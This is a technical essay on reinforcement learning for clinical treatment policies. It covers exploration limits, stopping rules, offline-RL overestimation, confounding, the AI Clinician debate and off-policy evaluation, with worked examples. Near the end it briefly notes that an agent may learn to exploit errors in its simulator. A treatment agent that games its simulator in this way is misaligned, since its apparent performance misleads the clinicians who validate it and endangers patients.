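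Deciding what counts as uncertain is hard. In *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support via Digital Twin*, Qin, Yu and Wang (2025) train five networks and ask an expert when the networks' action values disagree by more than about 20 per cent of the average value. A disagreement of 1 point therefore triggers a question if the average value is 1 but not if it is 10, although the risk of choosing wrongly may be the same. Five networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same mistake, so the system needs its other safeguard, a fixed rule that blocks actions when vital signs are out of range or drugs conflict. Qin and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic patients.

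### Controls to set before the first patient

The team should first write down the range of allowed actions, then limit exploration to a subrange where clinicians would be content with any choice. For a meal dose, that might mean varying a parameter by up to 5 per cent around its current value. If clinicians can't name such a subrange, the agent shouldn't explore.

Scheduled updates, such as the weekly ones in Oralytics, give the team time to examine each new version before it reaches patients. The team can run the old and new policies on the same stored states and hold back the update if too many recommendations change, or if any changes too much. It should also compare each version with the one clinicians originally approved, because a dose limited to a 10 per cent change per weekly update could still triple in 12 weeks. Qin and colleagues slow their updates by moving the network only 1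 per cent of the way to its new weights each time, but this doesn't limit how far the policy can change over many updates.

Checking updates by hand can make a trial difficult to repeat, because other scientists can't reproduce changes that staff made whenever they felt uneasy. The Oralytics team therefore wanted its algorithm to run without ad hoc changes. If the trial protocol states the conditions for holding back an update, staff can check updates and others can still repeat the trial. Questions about approving software that changes after release belong with the safety case.

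Pooling data across patients speeds up learning, but one faulty update then reaches every patient at once. Releasing each update to a small group of patients first limits the damage. The team should also check the results separately for groups who may respond differently.

Logs need to contain more than states, actions and rewards. Oralytics also recorded the probability of each action, the random seeds and every code change. Researchers can use the probabilities to estimate later how a different policy would have performed. If the agent sent a prompt with a probability of 0.2, that case must count five times to represent all the similar occasions. The probabilities need to be logged at the time because nobody can reconstruct them reliably once the software has changed.

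A fallback policy takes over when something breaks, which happens often. Trella and colleagues list seven incidents during the Oralytics trial. In two of them, the service was down for two days and affected 23 and 24 participants. The app stored a schedule for the full 70 days and renewed it each morning, so it kept using the last one during the outages. When data were missing or damaged, the agent stored them but didn't learn from them. For insulin, the natural fallback is the last set of doses a clinician approved.

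Some failures began outside the learning software. Trella and colleagues describe how another part of the system timed out waiting for the agent's response and sent blank schedules to some phones. Staff noticed on a dashboard that few participants had prompts scheduled. Ideally, automatic alarms would catch too few actions as well as too many. Despite this care, an engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, or 9 per cent.

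Stopping rules set in advance when learning ends and the fallback takes over, for one patient or for all. Suppose a group of patients normally averages two severe lows a month, and the team stops learning if there are six or more. The chance of a false alarm is 1.7 per cent in any one month and 18 per cent over a year. If learning triples the true rate, the rule still has a 45 per cent chance of missing the increase in the first month. Severe events alone are too rare to give an early warning, so the rule should also count milder signs, such as readings below 54 or doses that the safety limit had to cut.

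## Learning from past patient records instead

Offline learning needs no experiments on patients during training, and the team can examine the finished policy for a year before using it on a patient. But the records can't correct a wrong guess about a treatment that clinicians rarely or never gave. An online agent that overestimates a treatment will try it and can correct the estimate from the result, which an offline agent can't do. Because the offline agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

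### How a rare treatment comes to look best

Suppose 1,002 past patients were in the same state, and clinicians gave each of them a low, medium or high dose of a drug. The value of a dose is the percentage of patients who survive after receiving it.

| Dose | Patients who received it | True value | Value estimated from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 600 | 70 | 70 |
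| High | 2 | 40 | 100 |

Both patients on the high dose survived, which has a 16 per cent chance of happening if the true survival rate is 40 per cent. The agent therefore gives everyone in this state the high dose and predicts that they will all survive, but 60 per cent die.

In the other 84 per cent of cases, at least one of the two patients dies. The estimated survival rate for the high dose is then 50 or 0 per cent, and the agent correctly chooses the medium dose. These estimates are right on average, but the agent acts on them only when they are too high. Across many states like this one, the agent's predicted survival rate would be 74.8 per cent, but the actual rate would be 65.2 per cent. The clinicians, who gave nearly everyone a low or medium dose, achieved 65.9 per cent, so the agent appears to beat them by almost nine points but actually does slightly worse.

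The Bellman equation then carries the error back to earlier decisions, because the value of an action includes the highest value in the next state. As a result, the agent steers patients towards the states it overrates most. Suppose that one step earlier, treatment A leads to this state and treatment B leads to a state where the best action is really worth 80. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent values A at 99 and B at 79.2, so it chooses A. Thousands of records of A would not help, because they already show correctly where A leads, and the error is in the value of that next state.

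A neural network can also overrate a dose that no patient in the records received. If survival rises from 60 to 70 per cent between the low and medium doses, the network may predict 80 per cent for a high dose that is toxic. Riachi and colleagues cite work showing that such overestimates occur even when every record comes from an optimal policy. This makes sense because the best clinicians rarely give bad treatments, so their records contain little evidence against those treatments.

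The errors can be very large in real data. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained agents to choose drugs for stroke patients. Across about 450 training runs, the agents' own action values implied gains 5 to 131 times as large as those estimated by a separate model fitted to value the finished policy.

### Keeping the agent close to the records

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) removes rare actions before the agent chooses. In the version for a fixed list of actions, a model first estimates the behaviour policy, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$, which is how often clinicians take each action in each state. The agent may then consider only actions for which

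$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s)} \ge f$$

In the example, the low dose is 0.67 times as common as the medium dose, and the high dose is 0.003 times as common. A threshold $f$ of 0.1 removes the high dose and lets the agent choose between the low and medium doses. A threshold of 0.7 also removes the low dose, and at 1 the agent copies whatever clinicians did most often.

BCQ cannot discover that a rare treatment is better. It also depends on the model of clinicians' behaviour, and its threshold applies to proportions instead of numbers of patients. In a state with only 20 past patients, 18 on the medium dose and two on the high one, the high dose would pass a threshold of 0.1 based on just two patients.

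Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the values of the unsupported ones. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, give its training objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CQL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}} + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \in A}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

The first term is the usual error in the Bellman equation. Inside the brackets, the first average covers all possible actions in the recorded states, and the second covers only the actions clinicians took. Training minimises the whole expression, so it lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of the recorded actions back up. $\alpha$ sets how strong this effect is.

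For a simple table of values, and with half the squared error as the first term, the result has an exact form. If clinicians chose an action in a share $p$ of cases and there are $K$ actions, CQL changes its estimated value by

$$-\alpha\left(\frac{1}{Kp} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the high dose's score falls from 100 to −66, while the low and medium doses each gain less than half a point. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.18 makes the agent choose the medium dose.

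A value of −66 can't be a survival rate, so a clinician can no longer read the agent's values as predictions. The penalty also depends only on the share of patients who received the treatment, not on how many did. With a hundred times as many records in the same proportions, 200 patients would have received the high dose. If it really was worth 90, that would be enough to show it convincingly, but CQL would still subtract 166 points and reject it.

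Tan and colleagues used CQL and the records of more than 11,000 patients to train an agent that sets tube feeding in intensive care. Four levels each of calories, protein and water make 64 combinations, of which only 51 occur in the records. The researchers removed the other 13, but the penalty was still necessary because some of the remaining combinations may never have been given to a patient like the one being treated. They estimate from the same kind of records that the policy would reduce mortality from 22.8 to 18.8 per cent, but the agent has not been used to feed any patient.

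Implicit Q-learning goes further and never calculates the value of an unrecorded action during training. In the Bellman equation, it replaces the highest value in the next state with a number $V(s)$, fitted only to the actions that clinicians took:

$$V(s) = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\left[\,w\,(Q(s,a) - v)^2\right], \qquad w = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) > v \\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

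With $\tau$ at 0.5, all errors count equally and $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions, 66.1 in the example. With $\tau$ at 0.9, an action better than $v$ counts nine times as much as a worse one, and $V$ rises to 69.4, close to the value of the medium dose. The two lucky patients hardly affect $V$ at this setting, but at 0.999 they outweigh almost everyone else and $V$ reaches 88.7. The designer therefore has to choose between a low $\tau$, which lets mediocre decisions lower $V$, and a high one, which brings back the overestimation.

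Implicit Q-learning gets a policy by copying the recorded decisions, with more weight on those whose value exceeds $V$. It can't recommend anything that clinicians never did, and a rare action that happened to turn out well still gets extra weight.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn treatment from records, relied on a simple cut-off for rare actions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The records covered 96,000 patients, all from intensive care units in the United States, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

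The team clustered the patients' measurements into 750 states and gave the agent 25 actions, each pairing one of five fluid doses with one of five doses of blood-pressure drug. Later sepsis studies adopted the same set of actions. The agent earned 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per four-hour step. Riachi and colleagues describe how the team repeated the clustering 500 times, learned a policy from each version, and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit.

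Choosing the best of 500 policies has the same risk as choosing the best of three doses. If each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, about 25 of the 500 will be too high, and the policies with those limits are more likely to be chosen. The team sensibly tested the chosen policy on a second database from other hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the AI Clinician's treatments had, on average, a reliably higher value than the doctors', and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended.

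The first prominent caution came in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which three members of the same team co-wrote. It uses sepsis as its example and recommends checking whether the agent has all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation effectively rests on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in practice. One sepsis policy was tested on 3,855 patients, but the evidence was equivalent to only a few dozen, because so few doctors had treated patients as the policy would have. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining current practice, and less so for finding new treatments.

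Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) were more hostile in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered them point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

One objection to the AI Clinician was that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the scoring method keeps only patients whose treatment matched the policy, and patients who received no drugs were the healthiest. They add that this can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more of the blood-pressure drug than doctors gave. They are right about the no-drug policy, but their explanation also shows that a policy can score well because of which patients the method keeps. The AI Clinician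 keeps a different group of patients, and the reply doesn't rule out that this group was unusually healthy too.

To address the worry about rare actions, the team counted how often doctors had taken the recommended action in each state. Doctors had taken it more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5 per cent of the time or less in the other 237, almost a third. In those 237 states, a few patients who happened to do well can determine the recommendation, as Ji and colleagues later found when they rebuilt the system.

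The reply also reports testing the model of how patients move between states. In simulations of patients treated under the doctors' policy, 22.47 per cent died, compared with 22.5 per cent in the records. This shows that the model reproduces the results of the care it learned from, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for other treatments, which the agent used to choose its policy.

Komorowski and colleagues made the stronger case on other points. Jeter's group had tried to reproduce the results with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their version could not learn when to start either one. They also drew conclusions from a single patient. Jeter's group preferred to reward normal blood pressure, but Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which improving such short-term measurements worsened survival.

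Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour steps are coarse and that the agent might have learned some wrong decisions. They also pointed out a flaw in the comparison of matching doses, in which a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said they had never claimed otherwise.

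### Sicker patients get more treatment

Avoiding rare actions doesn't help when the records are misleading about common ones. The usual cause is confounding, where something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues explain that the sickest sepsis patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, so early fluids can look harmful.

Suppose there are 2,000 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. Treatment raises survival from 95 to 97 per cent in mild cases and from 60 to 70 per cent in severe ones. Doctors treat 20 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the severe ones.

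| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 200, of whom 194 survive | 800, of whom 760 survive |
| Severe cases | 800, of whom 560 survive | 200, of whom 120 survive |
| Overall survival | 75.4% | 88.0% |

The treatment helps both groups, but when they are combined it appears to reduce survival by nearly 13 percentage points. An agent whose state leaves out severity would therefore learn to treat nobody. Its predicted survival rate would be 88 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent under the doctors, but the actual rate would be 77.5 per cent. BCQ and CQL would allow this policy because half the patients in the records went untreated. Increasing the number of records from two thousand to two million would not correct the error.

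Adding severity to the state would solve the problem here, but in practice doctors also respond to things nobody records, such as a patient's colour or how breathless they sound. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* names such clinical impressions as a source of bias and recommends treating the output of most of these algorithms as hypotheses.

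Confounding can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Because an agent chooses whichever treatment looks best, confounding in either direction tends to make its policy look like an improvement.

### A gain in stroke treatment that disappeared

Rhee's stroke study shows this happening with real patients. The main analysis covers 44,894 people treated at 20 South Korean hospitals. On admission and again at discharge, the agent chose among six strategies for preventing blood clots, some of which included a statin. The reward came mostly from a disability score three months later, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and each point on that scale changes the reward by 0.167.

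With the usual kind of reward, the agent's policy scored 0.0069 better than the doctors', a barely statistically significant difference. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard check suggested that only a very strong unmeasured confounder could account for this larger gain, which is still only 6 per cent of one point of disability.

Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability score from 743 features recorded before treatment, and rewarded the agent for the difference between the actual and predicted scores. When Rhee adjusted both the final reward and the penalty for deterioration this way, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. In a second analysis, of 35,744 patients followed for a year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

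In theory the adjustment should not have affected the gap between the two policies' values, because it changes a patient's reward by the same amount whatever the treatment. The gap can close only if the original estimate had failed to account properly for how ill patients were at the start. Either the agent's 421-feature state lacked some of the information in the prediction, or the network used that information poorly. The policy then got credit for choosing treatments that patients with a better outlook had received.

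The one-year comparison is more convincing because the two rewards at three months differ in more than the adjustment for severity. The adjusted one also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27 per cent by Rhee's estimate. Allowing for that, the benefit would still be less than 3 per cent of a disability point.

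The study provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning could help where there is more to learn. More than 98 per cent of the features were the same at both decisions, so the agent had hardly any sequence to plan over, and these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely. Still, training the agent with CQL, which discourages rare actions, did not protect it, and a team that looked only at the p-value of 0.0002 would have announced an improvement.

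### A policy that mostly agrees with doctors

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) followed the advice to refine current practice in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Loop diuretics make the body shed excess fluid, and doctors often disagree about when to start and stop them. The researchers used records of 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by patients who needed extra oxygen. Once a day, for up to eight days, the agent decided whether to give the drug. It earned 100 points if the patient left hospital alive or was still alive on day eight, and lost 100 if the patient died.

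Their method, PROP-RL, groups patients into 60 states and combines BCQ with a penalty for entering parts of the model with little data. It then leaves the decision to doctors in states where the choice makes little difference to the outcome, which were 36 of the 60. In another 22, the agent recommended what most doctors already did. It went against the majority in only two states, where it always recommended the diuretic and doctors gave it about a third of the time.

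The researchers trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

| | Stays | Mortality under doctors | Estimated mortality under the policy | Estimated reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 6,805 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 (−0.03 to 1.05) |
| Stays that included either of the two disputed states | 2,152 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.75) |

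The reductions amount to about 35 deaths among all the test patients and about 34 in the smaller group, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from stays that included those two states. The evidence for those states is far better than for the AI Clinician's rarest recommendations, because doctors gave the diuretic on more than a thousand patient-days in the two states in the test year alone.

Without deferring to doctors, no version of the policy agreed with them often enough for the researchers to evaluate it. The researchers also varied how they split the data and defined the states. When they used only one split and one definition, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5 per cent, higher than the doctors'.

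Confounding could still explain the result. Patients in the two states were older than average, with signs of both excess fluid and mild kidney trouble. If doctors withheld the diuretic from those whose kidneys worried them most, the untreated patients would have been sicker, and the drug would look better than it is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding may remain and call for prospective testing. The disputed part of their policy is unusually easy to test, because an ordinary randomised trial could show whether the diuretic helps these patients, without reinforcement learning.

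### Where the risk goes

Offline learning is safer during training, but a fixed offline policy can be more dangerous than an online agent after release. Suppose both initially wrongly estimate that the high dose in the earlier example saves everyone. The online agent updates its estimate after each patient and would switch to the medium dose after about three patients on average. The fixed policy never switches. If 1,000 patients reach that state before anyone notices, about 300 more die than would have on the medium dose.

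The offline policy gives the team time to find such a mistake before release, and counting how many patients received each recommended treatment would expose this one immediately. Confounding is harder to find, because thousands of patients may have received the misleading treatment. Gottesman and colleagues also warn that a policy may not work at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment have changed.

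Advice learned from records may also be weakest for the patients doctors most need help with. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a system that ranks sepsis treatments by the mortality of similar past patients. The system learns from the same kind of records, though it doesn't use reinforcement learning. Among 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions overall but appeared to do worse for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

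The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Always following the system's single recommendation would have produced the treatment an expert panel judged best in 31.8 per cent of decisions. Physicians without advice chose that treatment in 47.1 per cent of decisions, and those who saw the recommendation chose it in 56.3 per cent, often by improving on poor advice. The difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance. A doctor who has time to think can therefore reduce some of the risk of an offline policy, but nobody is there to correct a pump that sets insulin at three in the morning.

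Records from home have their own weaknesses. A pump's software calculates doses from readings that it stores, so the records include everything that determined each dose. But the software always responds to the same readings in the same way, so the records contain almost no examples of different doses given for the same readings. Doctors' decisions may also vary too little. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* found that information about treatment did not significantly improve predictions of how sepsis would progress, and suggests a lack of variation in treatment as a reason. A nurse's decisions about which patients to phone probably vary more, but they may depend on how a patient sounded last week, which isn't in the data.

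A monitoring service can collect better records through the limited exploration described earlier. If it chooses at random between two options that clinicians would accept, such as calling a patient today or tomorrow, unrecorded reasons can't influence the choice, and the records will include enough patients who received each option. The agent can still learn offline from these records.

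## Testing a policy before and during its first use on patients

Past records only show how patients fared under clinicians, so a team that has trained a policy on those records has to estimate how patients would fare under it. In off-policy evaluation, the team holds back some patients' records from training and uses them to estimate the total reward the policy would have earned.

### Finding patients whose care matched the policy

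Importance sampling looks for patients who happened to receive the treatment the policy recommends. Some of these treatment sequences are much rarer than others, so each patient gets a weight:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that clinicians would, and $G_i$ is patient $i$'s total reward. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives weighted importance sampling, while dividing by the number of patients gives ordinary importance sampling, whose estimates are correct on average but vary more.

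Most finished policies always choose the same action in a given state. The numerator is then 1 if the clinician did what the policy would have done and 0 if not, so a single disagreement reduces the patient's weight to zero. If the two have an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each decision, they agree on all 20 decisions for $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2 per cent, of patients, so only about 115 of 10,000 patients count towards the estimate.

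| Decisions per patient | Full matches in 10,000 at 80% agreement | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (one day, every four hours) | 2,621 | 7,351 | 9,415 |
| 20 | 115 | 3,585 | 8,179 |
| 24 (one day, every hour) | 47 | 2,920 | 7,857 |
| 288 (one day, every five minutes) | 0 | 0 | 553 |

If an insulin pump makes a decision every five minutes and the new policy agrees with existing care on 80 per cent of decisions, only about one day in $10^{28}$ would match fully. The policy would have to agree on 98.5 per cent of decisions for 1.2 per cent of days to match. Importance sampling can therefore evaluate a small adjustment to a pump's behaviour, but not a substantially new way of dosing. A variant that weights each reward only by the decisions made before it is of limited help, because insulin works for hours and, at 80 per cent agreement, only 1.2 per cent of the data is left after 100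 minutes.

An agent that sends messages is much easier to evaluate if each message is judged by its immediate effect, because each importance weight then covers a single decision and doesn't have to be multiplied across a sequence of them. For agents whose actions have delayed effects, a longer time step makes both evaluation and learning easier.

### How many patients the estimate rests on

The 115 matching patients don't all count equally if their treatments differed in how common they were. The effective sample size allows for this:

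$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is 115. If one of the 115 patients once received a treatment that clinicians choose 1 per cent of the time in that state instead of 80 per cent, that patient's weight is 80 times that of any other patient. It makes up 41 per cent of the total weight, and the effective sample size drops to about 6. If around 80 per cent of patients survive, the 95 per cent margin of error for the survival rate is roughly 7 percentage points with 115 patients and more than 30 with 6. Even with equal weights, an effective sample of 1,000 would need the records of about 87,000 patients.

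The team must estimate the clinicians' probabilities, and very small estimates produce very large weights. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) raises any probability below 1 in 10,000 to that level, so a single decision can multiply a patient's weight by at most 10,000. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes the estimated behaviour with 5 per cent random choice. With 25 possible actions, as in most sepsis studies, that would limit the multiplier to 500. Both precautions are reasonable, but they can change the result, so a team should report it at several limits.

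### Fitted Q-evaluation

The other common method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a neural network to predict the policy's action values. For each recorded decision it calculates a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

and adjusts the network so that its value for the recorded state and action moves towards $y$. It repeats this until the values settle, then averages the values of the policy's actions in patients' first states. The difference from Q-learning is that the target uses the action the policy would take next, even if another action has a higher estimated value.

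Fitted Q-evaluation can combine parts of different patients' care. Suppose one patient received the policy's treatment on Monday but not on Tuesday. Another received a different treatment on Monday, reached the same state as the first patient on Tuesday and then received the policy's treatment. Importance sampling discards both patients, while fitted Q-evaluation uses the first patient's Monday and the second patient's Tuesday. With 10,000 patients, 20 decisions each and 80 per cent of decisions matching the policy, fitted Q-evaluation can use about 160,000 matching decisions, instead of only the 2,300 from patients whose every treatment matched.

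Fitted Q-evaluation relies on the two patients being interchangeable on Tuesday, which they are only if the state contains everything relevant. Small errors also add up, because each value is calculated from the next one. If the network overestimates by 0.1 points at every step, the total error can reach 10 points with a discount factor of 0.99. The network also produces an estimate however few patients support it, so a reviewer should ask for the effective sample size even when the main result comes from fitted Q-evaluation.

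Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods. For a single decision, the estimate for one patient is

$$\hat{V}(s) + \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\left(r - \hat{Q}(s,a)\right)$$

The first term is the network's prediction of the policy's value. The second corrects it using the network's prediction error for the recorded action, weighted as in importance sampling. The estimate is correct on average if either the network or the model of clinicians' behaviour is correct.

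Many studies now report more than one estimate of a policy's value. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* uses four, including one from simulated stays in a model learned from the records. *EHR-MPC* (2026), another sepsis project, argues that neither importance sampling nor simulation is enough alone, and that agreement between them is stronger evidence. Agreement adds less evidence when the methods share inputs, as they often do. At the second hospital in the language-model sepsis study, the doubly robust estimate and the fitted Q-evaluation use the same policy probabilities, so an error in those probabilities would affect both.

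All these methods also rely on the same records. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says that doctors treating sepsis probably used information missing from the database. The comfort care that Ren and Liao describe is one example, since the records don't show whether doctors stopped a drug because the patient was receiving comfort care or because the patient had recovered.

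Suppose 1,000 patients are on a blood-pressure drug. Doctors stop it for 100 who move to comfort care, all of whom die, and 810 of the other 900 survive. A policy that never stops the drug matches how doctors treated the 900, so every method above would estimate its survival rate at 90 per cent, compared with 81 per cent under the doctors. If the 100 would have died even on the drug, the policy saves nobody. The effective sample size is 900, so confounding can mislead these methods even when that number is large.

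### Checking the estimates against known answers

In a simulator, researchers can check how wrong an estimate of a policy's performance was by running the policy and comparing the results, which they can't do with real records. *EpiCare*, a 2024 machine-learning conference paper by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, did this for eight invented diseases. Each disease has hidden states, and the agent receives only the symptoms and chooses among 16 treatments until the patient recovers or time runs out.

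For each disease they simulated a clinical trial with 131,072 patients, assigning treatments at random but with higher probability for those that work better on average. They trained seven kinds of agent on the data and measured each agent's true performance over 1,000 simulated patients. They then used five methods to estimate that performance from the records of another 131,072 patients. The table shows the typical error for three of these methods.

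| Agent | Ordinary importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling | Direct prediction of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recorded treatments | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 37.1 | 35.0 | 46.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 35.4 | 10.9 | 93.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 37.7 | 10.7 | 106.4 |

On one of the diseases, conservative Q-learning scored 79.4 and implicit Q-learning 76.5, while the simulated standard of care scored between 43 and 50. An error of 37 is therefore as large as the agent's entire gain over the standard of care, and even an error of 11 is too large for choosing between the best agents. The estimates were accurate for agents that mostly repeated the recorded treatments, but those are the agents for which a team least needs estimates.

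Conditions in EpiCare were unusually favourable for off-policy evaluation. Random assignment ruled out confounding, and the largest real trial of this kind enrolled 2,876 patients. But Hargrave and colleagues didn't test fitted Q-evaluation, and their direct method is a simpler relative of it. Frost and colleagues found fitted Q-evaluation reasonably accurate for their Q-learning agents, except on data averaged into windows. The evidence therefore shows that a team can't tell from the estimate whether off-policy evaluation has failed in a given case, not that it always fails.

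EpiCare also suggests that records from randomised trials are better to learn from than records of standard care. On the same disease, deep Q-learning scored 77.0 after learning from the randomised trial and −59.6 after learning from records of standard care, in which the simulated clinician rarely tried other treatments. In tests with smaller trials, it needed 2,048 patients to beat standard care, and with fewer than 256 it did worse than choosing at random.

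Similar problems have appeared in evaluations on real sepsis data. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public dataset, in which the algorithms' apparent performance varied greatly with the evaluation measure and the way the problem was set up. In some cases a random policy scored better than the trained ones. Including a random policy and a do-nothing policy in every evaluation would expose such cases and take almost no extra work.

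A policy can also be checked against a second hospital's records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports that an agent's estimated advantage over clinicians was 1.29 points at the hospital where it was developed and 0.39 points, about 70 per cent less, at another.

### VentPilot's extra days

A retrospective study of VentPilot, a ventilator adviser, published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, was large and careful but left open whether the system benefits patients. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on similar methods, discusses it in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). Of the 4,296 adults in the study, the researchers used data from 3,002 to develop the system, 283 to test it at the same hospital in Seoul and 1,011 to test it at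 the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting to make the groups comparable. Ventilator-free days are usually the days in the first 28 when a patient is alive and breathing without the machine. VentPilot also scored higher than the clinicians in fitted Q-evaluation, but that method measured the study's reward, so the result doesn't support the figure of 5.0 days.

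No doctor in the study acted on VentPilot's advice. The study compares patients whose doctors happened to choose similar settings with patients whose doctors didn't, and as Nonalgorithmic points out, agreement may be more common when a patient is easier to manage. Suppose half the patients are easier to manage for reasons nobody recorded. They average 22 ventilator-free days and the harder cases average 10, whatever settings the doctors choose. If doctors choose settings similar to the advice for 65 per cent of the easier cases and 40 per cent of the harder ones, the patients with similar care average 17.4 days and the rest average 14.4. The advice then appears to add three days even though it has no effect. Weighting can't correct this, because it only balances the factors in the records.

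To show a benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign patients or wards to care with or without VentPilot, then compare the groups as assigned, including patients whose doctors ignored its advice. If ventilator-free days vary between patients with a standard deviation of about 10, about 330 patients would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 3.1 days. Detecting a gain of one day would take about 3,100 patients.

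### Few policies get further than the records

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three tested them prospectively in people. Of those three policies, one controlled electrical brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, another guided treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery in a 2026 pilot, and the third was RL-DITR, the insulin adviser for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes discussed earlier. The count leaves out agents that learned during a trial, such as Oralytics, so more than three medical agents have reached patients.

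Recent reviews broadly agree on the order of testing before routine use. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* recommends tests on past records, then a silent run on current patients without showing clinicians the output, then a small live evaluation, and finally a comparative trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* adds a separate test of how clinicians handle the alerts. Both reviews describe testing for prediction tools. A policy also needs testing in a simulator, because its actions change what happens to the patient next.

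### The simulator

A simulator can show how the effects of a policy's decisions accumulate, including when they lead to states that clinicians' decisions never would, but the results depend on how accurately it simulates patients. RL-DITR was trained using a patient model learned from the records of 12,981 people in hospital. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports that the model's glucose predictions were wrong by 2.1 millimoles per litre on average, and by 2.3 at other hospitals. The target range is 3.9 to 10.0, so when the model predicts 5.5, an average error could mean that the true level is 3.4, which is below the range.

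An agent may also have learned to exploit errors in its simulator. According to a review of heart-support devices that Nonalgorithmic discusses, testing a policy in the simulator that trained it doesn't independently confirm that the policy works. The team needs a second simulator that was built differently, or at least virtual patients whose insulin sensitivity, meals and sensor errors differ from those in training.

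### Silent running

In silent running, the finished policy receives live data, and its recommendations are stored but not shown to clinicians. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this stage can measure missing data, changes in the data over time, delays and the number of alerts. Such problems are hard to find in a cleaned research dataset, where a blood test result is recorded under the time the sample was taken, even if the result arrived two hours later.

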